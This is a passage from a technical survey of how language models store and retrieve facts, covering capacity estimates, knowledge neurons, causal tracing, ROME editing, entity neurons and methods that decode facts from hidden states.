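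The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training, and this held across a wide range of sizes and designs. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 100 exposures, adding seven parts of useless text to each part of useful text cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text, much as a web address like wikipedia.org would, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

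*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. It measures all the information a model retains about a particular dataset, excluding what the model has learned about the general process behind the data. This covers more than facts in triple form, so the two figures need not agree. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) instead measures how narrow a transformer can be and still memorise a given number of items perfectly. The required width grows only logarithmically with that number over the range tested.

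Each invented person has six facts and, in the largest dataset, about 50 bits of information including the name. That is about 8.4 bits per triple, so at 2 bits per parameter, each triple needs a minimum of roughly four parameters. Hu and colleagues derive the same minimum from Allen-Zhu and Li's results. They compare it with 79 parameters per triple for GPTKB, which they get by dividing about 8 billion parameters by 101 million triples.

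GPTKB's completeness cannot be inferred from the gap between four and 79 parameters per triple, which at face value would mean that it contains about 5% of what GPT-4o-mini could store. OpenAI has not published the model's size, and the figure of 8 billion parameters comes from press and website estimates. The 101 million triples include false ones, and counting only the 31% that the judge labelled true raises the figure from 79 to about 255 parameters per triple. The model also uses its parameters for grammar, reasoning and other skills, and real training text repeats most facts far less evenly than Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies did.

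The same division gives very different results for the later crawls. Li estimates that GPT-4.1 has the factual capacity of an open model with 677 billion to 6.9 trillion parameters. GPTKB v1.5 contains 100 million triples, which would mean about 6,800 to 69,000 parameters per triple. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to store facts a hundred times less efficiently than GPT-4o-mini. Both crawls stopped at ten hops with about 100 million triples, so the ratio mainly reflects the size of the model and where the researchers stopped.

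Li's estimates cannot show how complete a crawl is either. Li infers a model's size from the number of rare facts it answers correctly, so using that size to estimate how many facts the model contains would be circular.

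## Locating a fact in particular layers

A crawl can only record what its prompts draw out, so researchers have also looked for facts inside the network. If each fact had its own place in the weights, they could read the facts from there without prompting the model. Studies from 2020 to 2022 made this seem plausible by linking factual answers to the feed-forward sublayers, to a few neurons per fact, and to a band of middle layers. Later experiments support a broad region but not a separate layer for each fact.

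### Feed-forward sublayers as memories

A feed-forward sublayer contains two matrices, K and V, with a simple function f between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write its output for an input vector x as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each pair of rows k_i and v_i belongs to one neuron. The product x · k_i measures how well the input matches the key k_i, and f sets negative matches to zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which determines how much of the value v_i the neuron adds to the hidden state. Geva and colleagues interpret the key as a detector for a pattern in the preceding text, and the value as making the words that tend to follow that pattern more likely. In their illustration, one key matches phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and its value makes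 "while" more likely.

They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. These were mostly surface patterns in layers 1 to 9, such as text ending in "substitutes", and more often topics in layers 10 to 16, such as television shows.

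These neurons respond to kinds of text, which is very different from storing triples. Each neuron's value also predicts little on its own. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word of the text that most activated its neuron in up to 3.5% of cases, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the whole sublayer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron. Examining the neurons one by one would therefore not reveal what the sublayer contributes to an answer.

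### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each. For a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they examined the neurons at the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They gave each neuron a score based on integrated gradients, a method that raises an activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the output:

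$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation, and P is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the activation in brackets. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. They then identified a fact's neurons as follows:

1. Score the neurons for each of several wordings of the fact, taken from ParaRel.
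2. For each wording, keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that recur in most wordings. The required share starts at 70% and changes for each relation until its facts have two to five neurons on average.

The third step aims to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words, but it can only remove neurons whose response changes with the wording. Every question about a capital has a city name as its answer, so a neuron that favours city names in general could remain.

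The procedure found 4.13 neurons per fact on average, a number largely fixed by the third step. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. But the 29% drop is partly built into the method. The integral above equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero, so Dai and colleagues selected neurons by nearly the same effect they then measured.

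Their test on text from the web is more independent. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on text that mentioned both the subject and the object, with the object hidden, and 0.019 on text selected only for mentioning the subject. The neurons are clearly related to the facts but do not entirely contain them, since a 29% reduction would lower a probability of 0.50 only to about 0.35.

Different facts can also share neurons. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so some of the neurons probably represent the relation. At 4.13 neurons each, the study's 27,738 facts required about 115,000 assignments to BERT-base's 36,864 neurons, or about three facts per neuron even if they were spread evenly.

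Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, suggests that such neurons do not store facts. He applied Dai and colleagues' scoring to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons for a prompt came from one group of 27, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight neurons were each among the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. Balogh concludes that these neurons route the output, for example by favouring common function words, and that the facts come from elsewhere.

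This is only suggestive, because it comes from one layer of one small model. Setting the 20 neurons to zero also raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of eight points, which is hard to reconcile with a formula that should select neurons whose removal lowers it. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, which is evidence against a common routing group there, but Balogh leaves the question open.

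### Causal tracing with an example

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and tests which hidden states can restore the answer. The method runs the same prompt, such as "Marie Curie was born in", three times.

1. **Clean run.** Run the model normally and save every hidden state.
2. **Damaged run.** Add random noise to the vectors for "Marie" and "Curie" before the first layer. The network can no longer tell whom the sentence is about.
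3. **Restored run.** Add the same noise, but replace one hidden state with its saved version, such as the one for "Curie" after layer 15. Let the network compute everything that follows.

If P stands for the probability of "Warsaw", the two measures are

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{damaged}} \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{damaged}}$$

Suppose the clean run gives Warsaw a probability of 0.60 and the damaged run gives it 0.05, so the total effect is 0.55. The table shows illustrative results for four separate restored runs.

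| Restored hidden state | P(Warsaw) | Indirect effect | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie", layer 15 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 4% |
| "Curie", layer 15 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 55% |
| "born", layer 15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 2% |
| "in", layer 45 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 95% |

The indirect effects add up to 0.85, more than the total effect, so they cannot be shares of a stored fact. Restoring the state at "in" recovers so much because that state already includes information that attention copied from "Curie". Likewise, the state at "Curie" after layer 15 includes everything that earlier layers added. A large indirect effect shows that the information is present at that point, but not which layer supplied it.

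The total effect can also serve as the control test in which the subject is removed. If it is close to zero, the template alone produces "Warsaw", and there is no fact about Marie Curie to locate.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is expected because the model computes its answer from those states.

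To find which sublayers were responsible, they restored the feed-forward and attention contributions separately. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once for this measurement because a single sublayer contributes little. A peak at one layer therefore reflects the combined effect of restoring a window of layers centred on it.

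In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state but kept the feed-forward sublayers at that token damaged. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one from higher layers still did. The feed-forward sublayers in between must therefore contribute to recalling the fact. Keeping the attention sublayers damaged instead did not have a similar effect.

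Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward sublayers detect the subject and add facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, and did not claim that each fact has its own layer.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by editing a model's weights to change the facts stored in them. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats W, the second matrix of one feed-forward sublayer, as a memory that maps a key vector k to a value vector Wk. The key is the pattern of activations across all the sublayer's neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as having its own key.

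To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", and average the activations at the last token to get k*.
2. **Find the value.** Search for an output vector v* that makes "Paris" probable when the sublayer produces it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
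3. **Change the matrix** so that k* produces v*:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

C summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by k* gives Ŵk* = v*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*) \cdot \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

If this fraction is close to zero for another landmark, the edit barely affects that landmark's output. If it is 0.5, that output moves half as much as the Space Needle's.

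Meng and colleagues collected false facts in a dataset called CounterFact and inserted 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The table shows how often the model then gave the new object a higher probability than the true one, both in the original wording and in paraphrases. The last column shows how often the model still gave the correct object a higher probability than the new one for similar subjects. All figures are percentages.

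| Method | New object preferred | In other wordings | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with limited changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Changing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. Its description of the physicist Robert Millikan stayed the same. Changing knowledge neurons, a method Dai and colleagues had developed for BERT, hardly worked.

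Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and they generalized best to other wordings at layer 18, near the peak of the traces. Each edit works in only one direction, so editing the Space Needle's location in the model does not change which landmark it names for Seattle. This fits the reversal curse.

A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was stored in that layer. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) converted the hidden state after each layer of GPT-2 XL into a ranking of next words. For "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (as in South Africa) reached the top at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was at the top by layer 24. The edit therefore seems to have added a shortcut to the new answer instead of replacing the original entry.

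Some edits also damage the whole model. When Benz and colleagues edited a model to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica", its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. This can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because the denominator in ROME's formula is then far from its usual size and the change to the weights becomes enormous. A corrected version of ROME avoids the problem.

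### Three stages of recall

Tracing shows where information about a subject is important, but not how the model gets from a name to an answer. A common account of this comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) and related work. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise it in three stages. For the prompt "The birthplace of Marie Curie is", they are:

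1. **Gathering the name.** Early attention sublayers bring information about "Marie" to the position of "Curie".
2. **Enrichment.** Early feed-forward sublayers add facts about Marie Curie to the hidden state at "Curie".
3. **Extraction.** Information about the relation, "birthplace", reaches the last token, "is". Attention there takes the matching fact from the state at "Curie".

Word order affects where a model retrieves a fact. In "Marie Curie was born in", a left-to-right model computes the state at "Curie" without access to "was born in". That state would need to contain many facts about her, or the network would have to do some of the retrieval later. According to Hochman and colleagues, earlier studies found that when the relation follows the name, the network can also retrieve facts at the relation's words and at the end of the prompt, using deeper layers. Someone who searches only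 at the subject's last token could miss facts retrieved at those other positions.

### The traced layer and the best layer to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where causal tracing locates it, as it should if that layer stores the fact. According to Benz and colleagues, the paper found that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the layer that tracing identifies. The Elon Musk example is a small illustration, in which Benz and colleagues got similar results from editing layer 7, which tracing had identified, and layer 17, the editing software's default.

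Tracing and editing results can differ because tracing finds a point where the original information is present, whereas editing requires a point where new information can still influence the answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the network processes a name in several necessary steps, and that an edit can succeed at any of them, wherever the fact came from.

The traced layer also depends on the wording of the question, as Benz and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL.

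| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

They chose these cases by hand and present them as a starting point for research, so the table does not show how large the variation usually is. If several neighbouring layers have almost the same effect, a small change in wording could also move the peak a long way without changing the computation much. Even then, the layer with the largest effect is not a useful way to locate the fact. The traces did tend to fall in the same general part of the network.

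Park and Jo provide broader evidence for such a region. They compared left-to-right models with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. In LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models of similar size, causal tracing located the main effect in the early-to-middle feed-forward sublayers at the subject's last token. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with equal confidence. The best layers to edit again overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit in each model by trial.

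The evidence is less settled on which sublayers matter most within this region. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way? (2025)* confirms that early feed-forward sublayers are important in GPT-style models, but reports that attention matters more in Qwen models. Park and Jo also found some early attention effects in Qwen2.5-7B, though the feed-forward effects were still the main ones.

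### Minimal paths through the layers

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers a model needs in order to turn a name into a particular answer. They looked for a path, meaning a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer but would not be enough if any layer were removed. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the correct answer is "German".

1. **Find where the path can end.** Take the hidden states for "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them into all later layers, so that those layers cannot add anything to them. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the end point. In the example it is layer 9.
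2. **Prepare a substitute.** Run the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the model answers "English", and save the hidden states for his name.
3. **Skip layers.** Send the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel" directly into a later layer, and fill the skipped layers with the states for Bill Gates. A jump to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English". A jump to layer 4 works, so layer 4 is the first layer on the path.
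4. **Repeat.** From the output of layer 4, make the longest jump that works, here to layer 8, and continue until no further processing of the name is necessary.

To look for a second path, the researchers reran the search and let it continue past the original end point. They tested each of two models on 2,000 prompts from CounterFact, using only facts that the model got right and that had one-token answers. The table gives average layer numbers and path lengths, and the lengths count the initial vectors as one step.

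| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Last layer of the main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

At least in these models, most facts needed several layers, so they can't each be located in a single layer. The evidence that paths skip layers is weaker for LLaMA than the paper's title suggests. Two-thirds of LLaMA's main paths skip no layers, and the averages imply that a path uses about five of the first five or six layers in LLaMA and about seven of the first nine in Qwen.

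The second paths challenge the idea of a fixed location more strongly. For about four in five facts, the model could also produce the answer with a different set of layers, usually deeper and more numerous. For about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the correct answer. They searched only some combinations of layers, so there may be more paths than they found.

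The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the models use the second paths in normal operation. The depth of these paths also depends on the method. Filling the skipped layers with earlier states for the same name, rather than states for another person, moved the average end of LLaMA's second path from layer 13.9 to layer 17.7 but hardly changed the main paths.

Even the state at the end of a path often does not contain the whole answer. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers only this final state and replaced all the earlier states, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. The model must sometimes use information about the name from several layers along the path when it processes the rest of the prompt.

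Causal tracing and the search for paths cannot distinguish recall from a guess based on the name "Angela Merkel", because recall and guessing would both pass through the early layers at her name. Repeating the experiments on facts that remain after Poerner and colleagues' filters remove those guessable from names would show whether recall takes a different or longer path.

### Neurons for single entities

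Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one entity, whatever the question. They call them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. To find the cell for Donald Trump, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every feed-forward neuron's activation at the last token of his name. They scored each neuron by

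$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where z is the activation relative to the neuron's usual level on 399 unrelated prompts. The score is high for neurons that respond strongly to the name and about equally in every prompt. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate.

The researchers did this for 200 well-known entities in seven models and got the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. Different spellings of "Barack Obama" mostly led to the same neuron, and the results were similarly stable for "FBI" and its full form and for names of Paris in other languages.

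Two experiments tested whether the neurons affect recall. In the first, Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of Obama's neuron by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Similar treatment had a clear and specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities. However, a negative multiplier reverses the neuron's contribution instead of just removing it, so the result shows that the neuron can block recall but doesn't establish that recall depends on it.

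In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X a hidden state averaged over many entities. They then activated one entity's neuron at that position. The table covers the 109 questions that the model had answered correctly with the real name, meaning that the first token of the right answer was among its top five predictions.

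| Change at "X" | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Neuron for the right entity | 63.3% |
| Neuron for another entity | 1.8% |

One neuron was therefore often enough to make the model answer as if the question had named the entity. The 63.3% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity. The effects were also weaker in the other six models, and all the entities were popular.

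Such a neuron corresponds to an entity, not a triple. It resembles a Wikidata identifier in that several names lead to it and it gives access to facts about one person. In at least one model, such neurons seem to serve partly as identifiers for some famous entities, although Razniewski and colleagues had objected that language models have no entity identifiers.

### A region instead of an address

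The experiments on left-to-right models all found that processing at the subject's name in the first part of the network is important, but they differ on which layers matter most.

| Measurement | Model | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest causal trace | GPT-2 XL | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| ROME edits that carry over best | GPT-2 XL | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| Average end of the main path | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 4.6 of 32 | 14% |
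| Average end of the main path | Qwen3 8B | 8.0 of 36 | 22% |
| Nearly all entity neurons | Qwen2.5-7B | 0–5 of 28 | up to 18% |

The differences partly reflect what each method measures. An entity neuron shows where the network recognizes a name, which should happen before it retrieves a particular fact. A path ends where the name needs no further processing, and a trace peaks where restoring one state repairs the most damage. Dai and colleagues examined the blank where BERT gives its answer, so their neurons, most of which they found in the top layers, do not fit in the table.

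The region is specific enough to be useful for editing, and it gives researchers a first place to look. In their survey of research on the internals of neural networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a location as a starting point. They point out that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism, because networks can process the same information in several places.

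### Why nobody can read a list of facts from the weights

These findings leave no simple way to turn the weights into a list of triples, even by examining the feed-forward neurons one at a time. The neurons Geva and colleagues studied respond to patterns such as television shows, and those Dai and colleagues identified must each contribute to several facts. A sublayer's output also combines hundreds of neurons, in proportions that depend on the input.

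ROME treats a whole sublayer as a memory in which any vector can serve as a key. Benz and colleagues note that this leaves infinitely many keys and no list of the ones that stand for real subjects. To get the key for Marie Curie, a researcher has to run her name through the earlier layers, and so must already know to ask about her. An invented name also produces a key and a value, so the memory, like a crawl, returns something even when the model knows nothing about the subject.

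Second paths to a fact also make it hard to prove that the fact is absent. If a researcher disables the layers that normally supply an answer and the model fails, other layers might still be able to produce it. Decoding facts from hidden states avoids some of these difficulties, but it also has to start from a name.

Entity neurons come closest to an index, and they might help with consolidation. If "Elbe" and "River Elbe" activate the same neuron, a program could treat this as evidence that both names refer to the same river before merging their entries. This would require access to the model's weights, and nobody has shown that it works for the obscure entities that make up much of a crawl.

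## Reading facts from hidden states

A model can give a false answer while its hidden states still contain the true one. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* with GPT-J, a left-to-right model with six billion parameters. In one prompt, they stated twice that the capital city of England is Oslo, then left the same sentence unfinished for GPT-J to complete. With prompts like this, the model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. When they instead applied a formula for the relation to the hidden state for the subject, here "England", the top prediction was true 54% of the time.

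### A relation as a linear formula

When GPT-J processes "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a hidden state s for "Davis" in a middle layer and a final hidden state o for "the", from which it predicts "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a linear formula can replace everything the network does between the two:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix W and the vector b belong to the relation "plays the instrument" and are the same for every musician. Estimating them takes eight known examples and four steps:

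1. Run the model on each example i and save its two states, s_i and o_i.
2. Compute the Jacobian J_i, a matrix that describes how much each number in o_i changes when each number in s_i changes slightly.
3. For a subject whose state s is close to s_i, the output is roughly o_i + J_i(s − s_i), which equals J_i s + (o_i − J_i s_i). Average the J_i to get W, and the terms in brackets to get b.
4. Multiply W by β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, because W alone underestimates how much the output changes between subjects.

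If the states were single numbers, with s_i = 2, o_i = 5, a slope of 3 and β = 1, the formula would be 3s − 1, and a new subject with s = 2.5 would get 6.5. To read a real fact, the researchers apply the formula to the state for another musician, such as Carol Jantsch, and convert the result into a ranking of words. The method does not require a second model.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J already got right, and checked whether the formula gave the same first token as the full model. It did so for more than half of the subjects in 48% of the relations. The formula did worst when the objects were names of people or companies. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time on this relation. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for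 the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

They also used the formula in reverse, to calculate how to change the state for Miles Davis so that GPT-J would answer "guitar". For almost all relations, such edits succeeded more often than the formula's output matched the model's answer. This is evidence that the model uses the information the formula extracts.

The test with false statements used 11,891 prompts of each of two kinds. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the true answer ranked first or in the top three.

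| Prompt | GPT-J, first | GPT-J, top three | Formula, first | Formula, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | 2 | 41 | 54 | 71 |
| Falsehood, then "Repeat exactly" | 3 | 25 | 63 | 78 |

The formula recovered many answers that misleading text in the prompt had suppressed. But GPT-J gave all of these answers without that text, so an ordinary question would have retrieved them too.

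### Which relations the formula suits

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) found similar variation in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The formula matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. These figures may be slightly high, because the researchers chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored.

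They could partly predict which relations would work by using a similar formula built from the neutral prompt "[S] is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. They recorded how high this formula ranked the model's answer to each question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the success of the relation's own formula, and the correlation was positive in all seven models they tested. They conclude that a fact is easier to decode when the model readily associates the answer with the entity. A crawl would probably collect many of these facts anyway.

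The vector b is the same for every subject, so decoding it alone resembles the control of removing the subject from the prompt. The table shows how many correct answers Rohweder and colleagues got with the full formula and with b alone.

| Relation | Subjects | Full formula | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| Position in a sport | 24 | 19 | 7 |
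| Sport played | 24 | 22 | 6 |

Naming a capital required the country's hidden state, whereas b alone was enough to guess some athletes' sports. In a test on countries whose capital is not their largest city, combining the b for capitals with the βWs for largest cities still produced 12 capitals, so b seems to determine which relation the formula computes.

Matching only the first token can also hide a failure. When asked where people had studied, OLMo-3-7B predicted "University" as the first token for 54 of 91 people. A formula that also predicts "University" for those people counts as successful without identifying any university.

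A hidden state can also reflect the wrong entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the formula for "is known for" ranked "whistlebl" first. Rohweder and colleagues trace this to Thommessen, a law firm known for digital whistleblowing. The two meanings of "Munich" in a crawl cause the same problem.

### Estimating how much a model knows about an entity

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used an entity's hidden state to predict how well a model would answer questions about it. Their method, KEEN, runs the model on a sentence such as "This document describes Napoleon". It averages the hidden states for the last token of the name over three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network, and computes

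$$\text{score} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

Here z is the averaged state after rescaling, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the weights θ on entities for which they had already measured the model's accuracy. Many papers call a small trained program like this a probe, but it is unrelated to a cloze probe.

The evaluation of KEEN used 3,472 entities, with about five questions on each, and kept a fifth of the entities for the final test. KEEN's scores correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for views of the entity's Wikipedia page. A correlation of 0.64, for example, means that the score accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between entities. KEEN also predicted what share of the claims in a generated biography would be true, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77 in two models. For the first of these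 models, however, the logarithm of page views did almost as well (0.65).

Training a model further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities raised their KEEN scores, while other entities' scores tended to fall. KEEN does not extract facts, but a crawler with access to hidden states could use it to skip names the model knows little about. GPTKB instead relied on the model to return an empty list for such names.

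### Putting a hidden state into words

The linear formula needs examples of each relation, and KEEN needs entities with known scores. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, avoid both by having a language model describe a hidden state. To read the largest city of the United States from a hidden state, they do the following:

1. Run the model on any text that mentions the United States, and save the state for "States".
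2. Run it on "The largest city in x", and replace the state for "x" with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue, and check whether "New York City" appears within 20 tokens.

On GPT-J, Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than trained classifiers for six of 12 relations, about as accurate for five, and worse for one. Its accuracy in identifying companies' chief executives was 47.8%, compared with 5.0% for the classifiers. However, the scoring favoured Patchscopes, because the researchers inserted the saved state at each layer in turn and counted a success if any attempt produced the answer, while each classifier had one guess.

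Patchscopes can also show how a model interprets a name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the states for "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B and had the model describe each one. It described a country in the United Kingdom for the first two layers, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife for layer 5, and Diana herself for layer 6.

Later methods train a separate reader model to answer questions about the hidden states, or activations, of a target model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) gives the reader the states for a whole text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such readers on several kinds of task and found that more varied training improved them. In one example, they trained the target model to play a game in which it gave hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The reader identified the word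 and the aim of the game.

### Whether the reader model supplies the fact

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after a state is inserted can add information. For example, the state for "States" may identify only the country, and later layers may then supply New York City. The fact still comes from the model under study if that model also reads the state, but a different reader model may supply the fact itself.

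In one test from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B received the original text and the question but no hidden states. It averaged 64% on six relations used in earlier studies, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes scored 38%. Tests on these relations therefore cannot show that a method that reads hidden states obtains anything beyond the input text.

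Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states, then answered the questions using only the reconstruction. This did about as well as LIT on most of the relations. A model reading the hidden states could therefore succeed by recovering the name "United States" and answering from its own knowledge.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained models on invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food, and varied which model had learned the facts. The table shows average accuracy over six attributes.

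| Models that had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Target and reader | 35% | 24% |
| Reader only | 37% | 27% |

The readers did just as well when the target had never learned the facts, so their answers did not show what the target knew. Guessing may explain part of the scores in the last two rows, where each attribute had at most ten possible values. The zeros come from a version with more values, which was a harsh test because the reader had to produce invented words it had never encountered to answer correctly.

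A version with real words gives fairer evidence. LIT identified 72% of people's countries when their names hinted at the answer, but only 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer helped. Reader models can therefore guess from names, as BERT did with French actors.

These results do not show that reading hidden states is impossible. Li and colleagues used models with about eight billion parameters, and they recommend testing readers on facts that only the target model has learned. The secret word in *Activation Oracles* is closer to such a fact, although a reader might guess it from hints in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists reconstruction of the input text as an obstacle to evaluating readers. It proposes using better training data and states from several layers, which may improve readers without solving that problem.

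### Correct answers that a model does not write

A linear classifier is less open to this objection, because it has too few weights to store who wrote which book. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used one to test whether models know more facts than they express. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and treated each question as follows:

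1. Sample 1,000 answers from the model, and add the answer it gives without random sampling.
2. Add the reference answer if it is missing, as it was for 64% of the questions.
3. Have another language model label each answer as correct or wrong.
4. Score all the answers, using either the model's output probabilities or its hidden states.

They define the model's knowledge of a fact, under a given scoring method, as

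$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}$$

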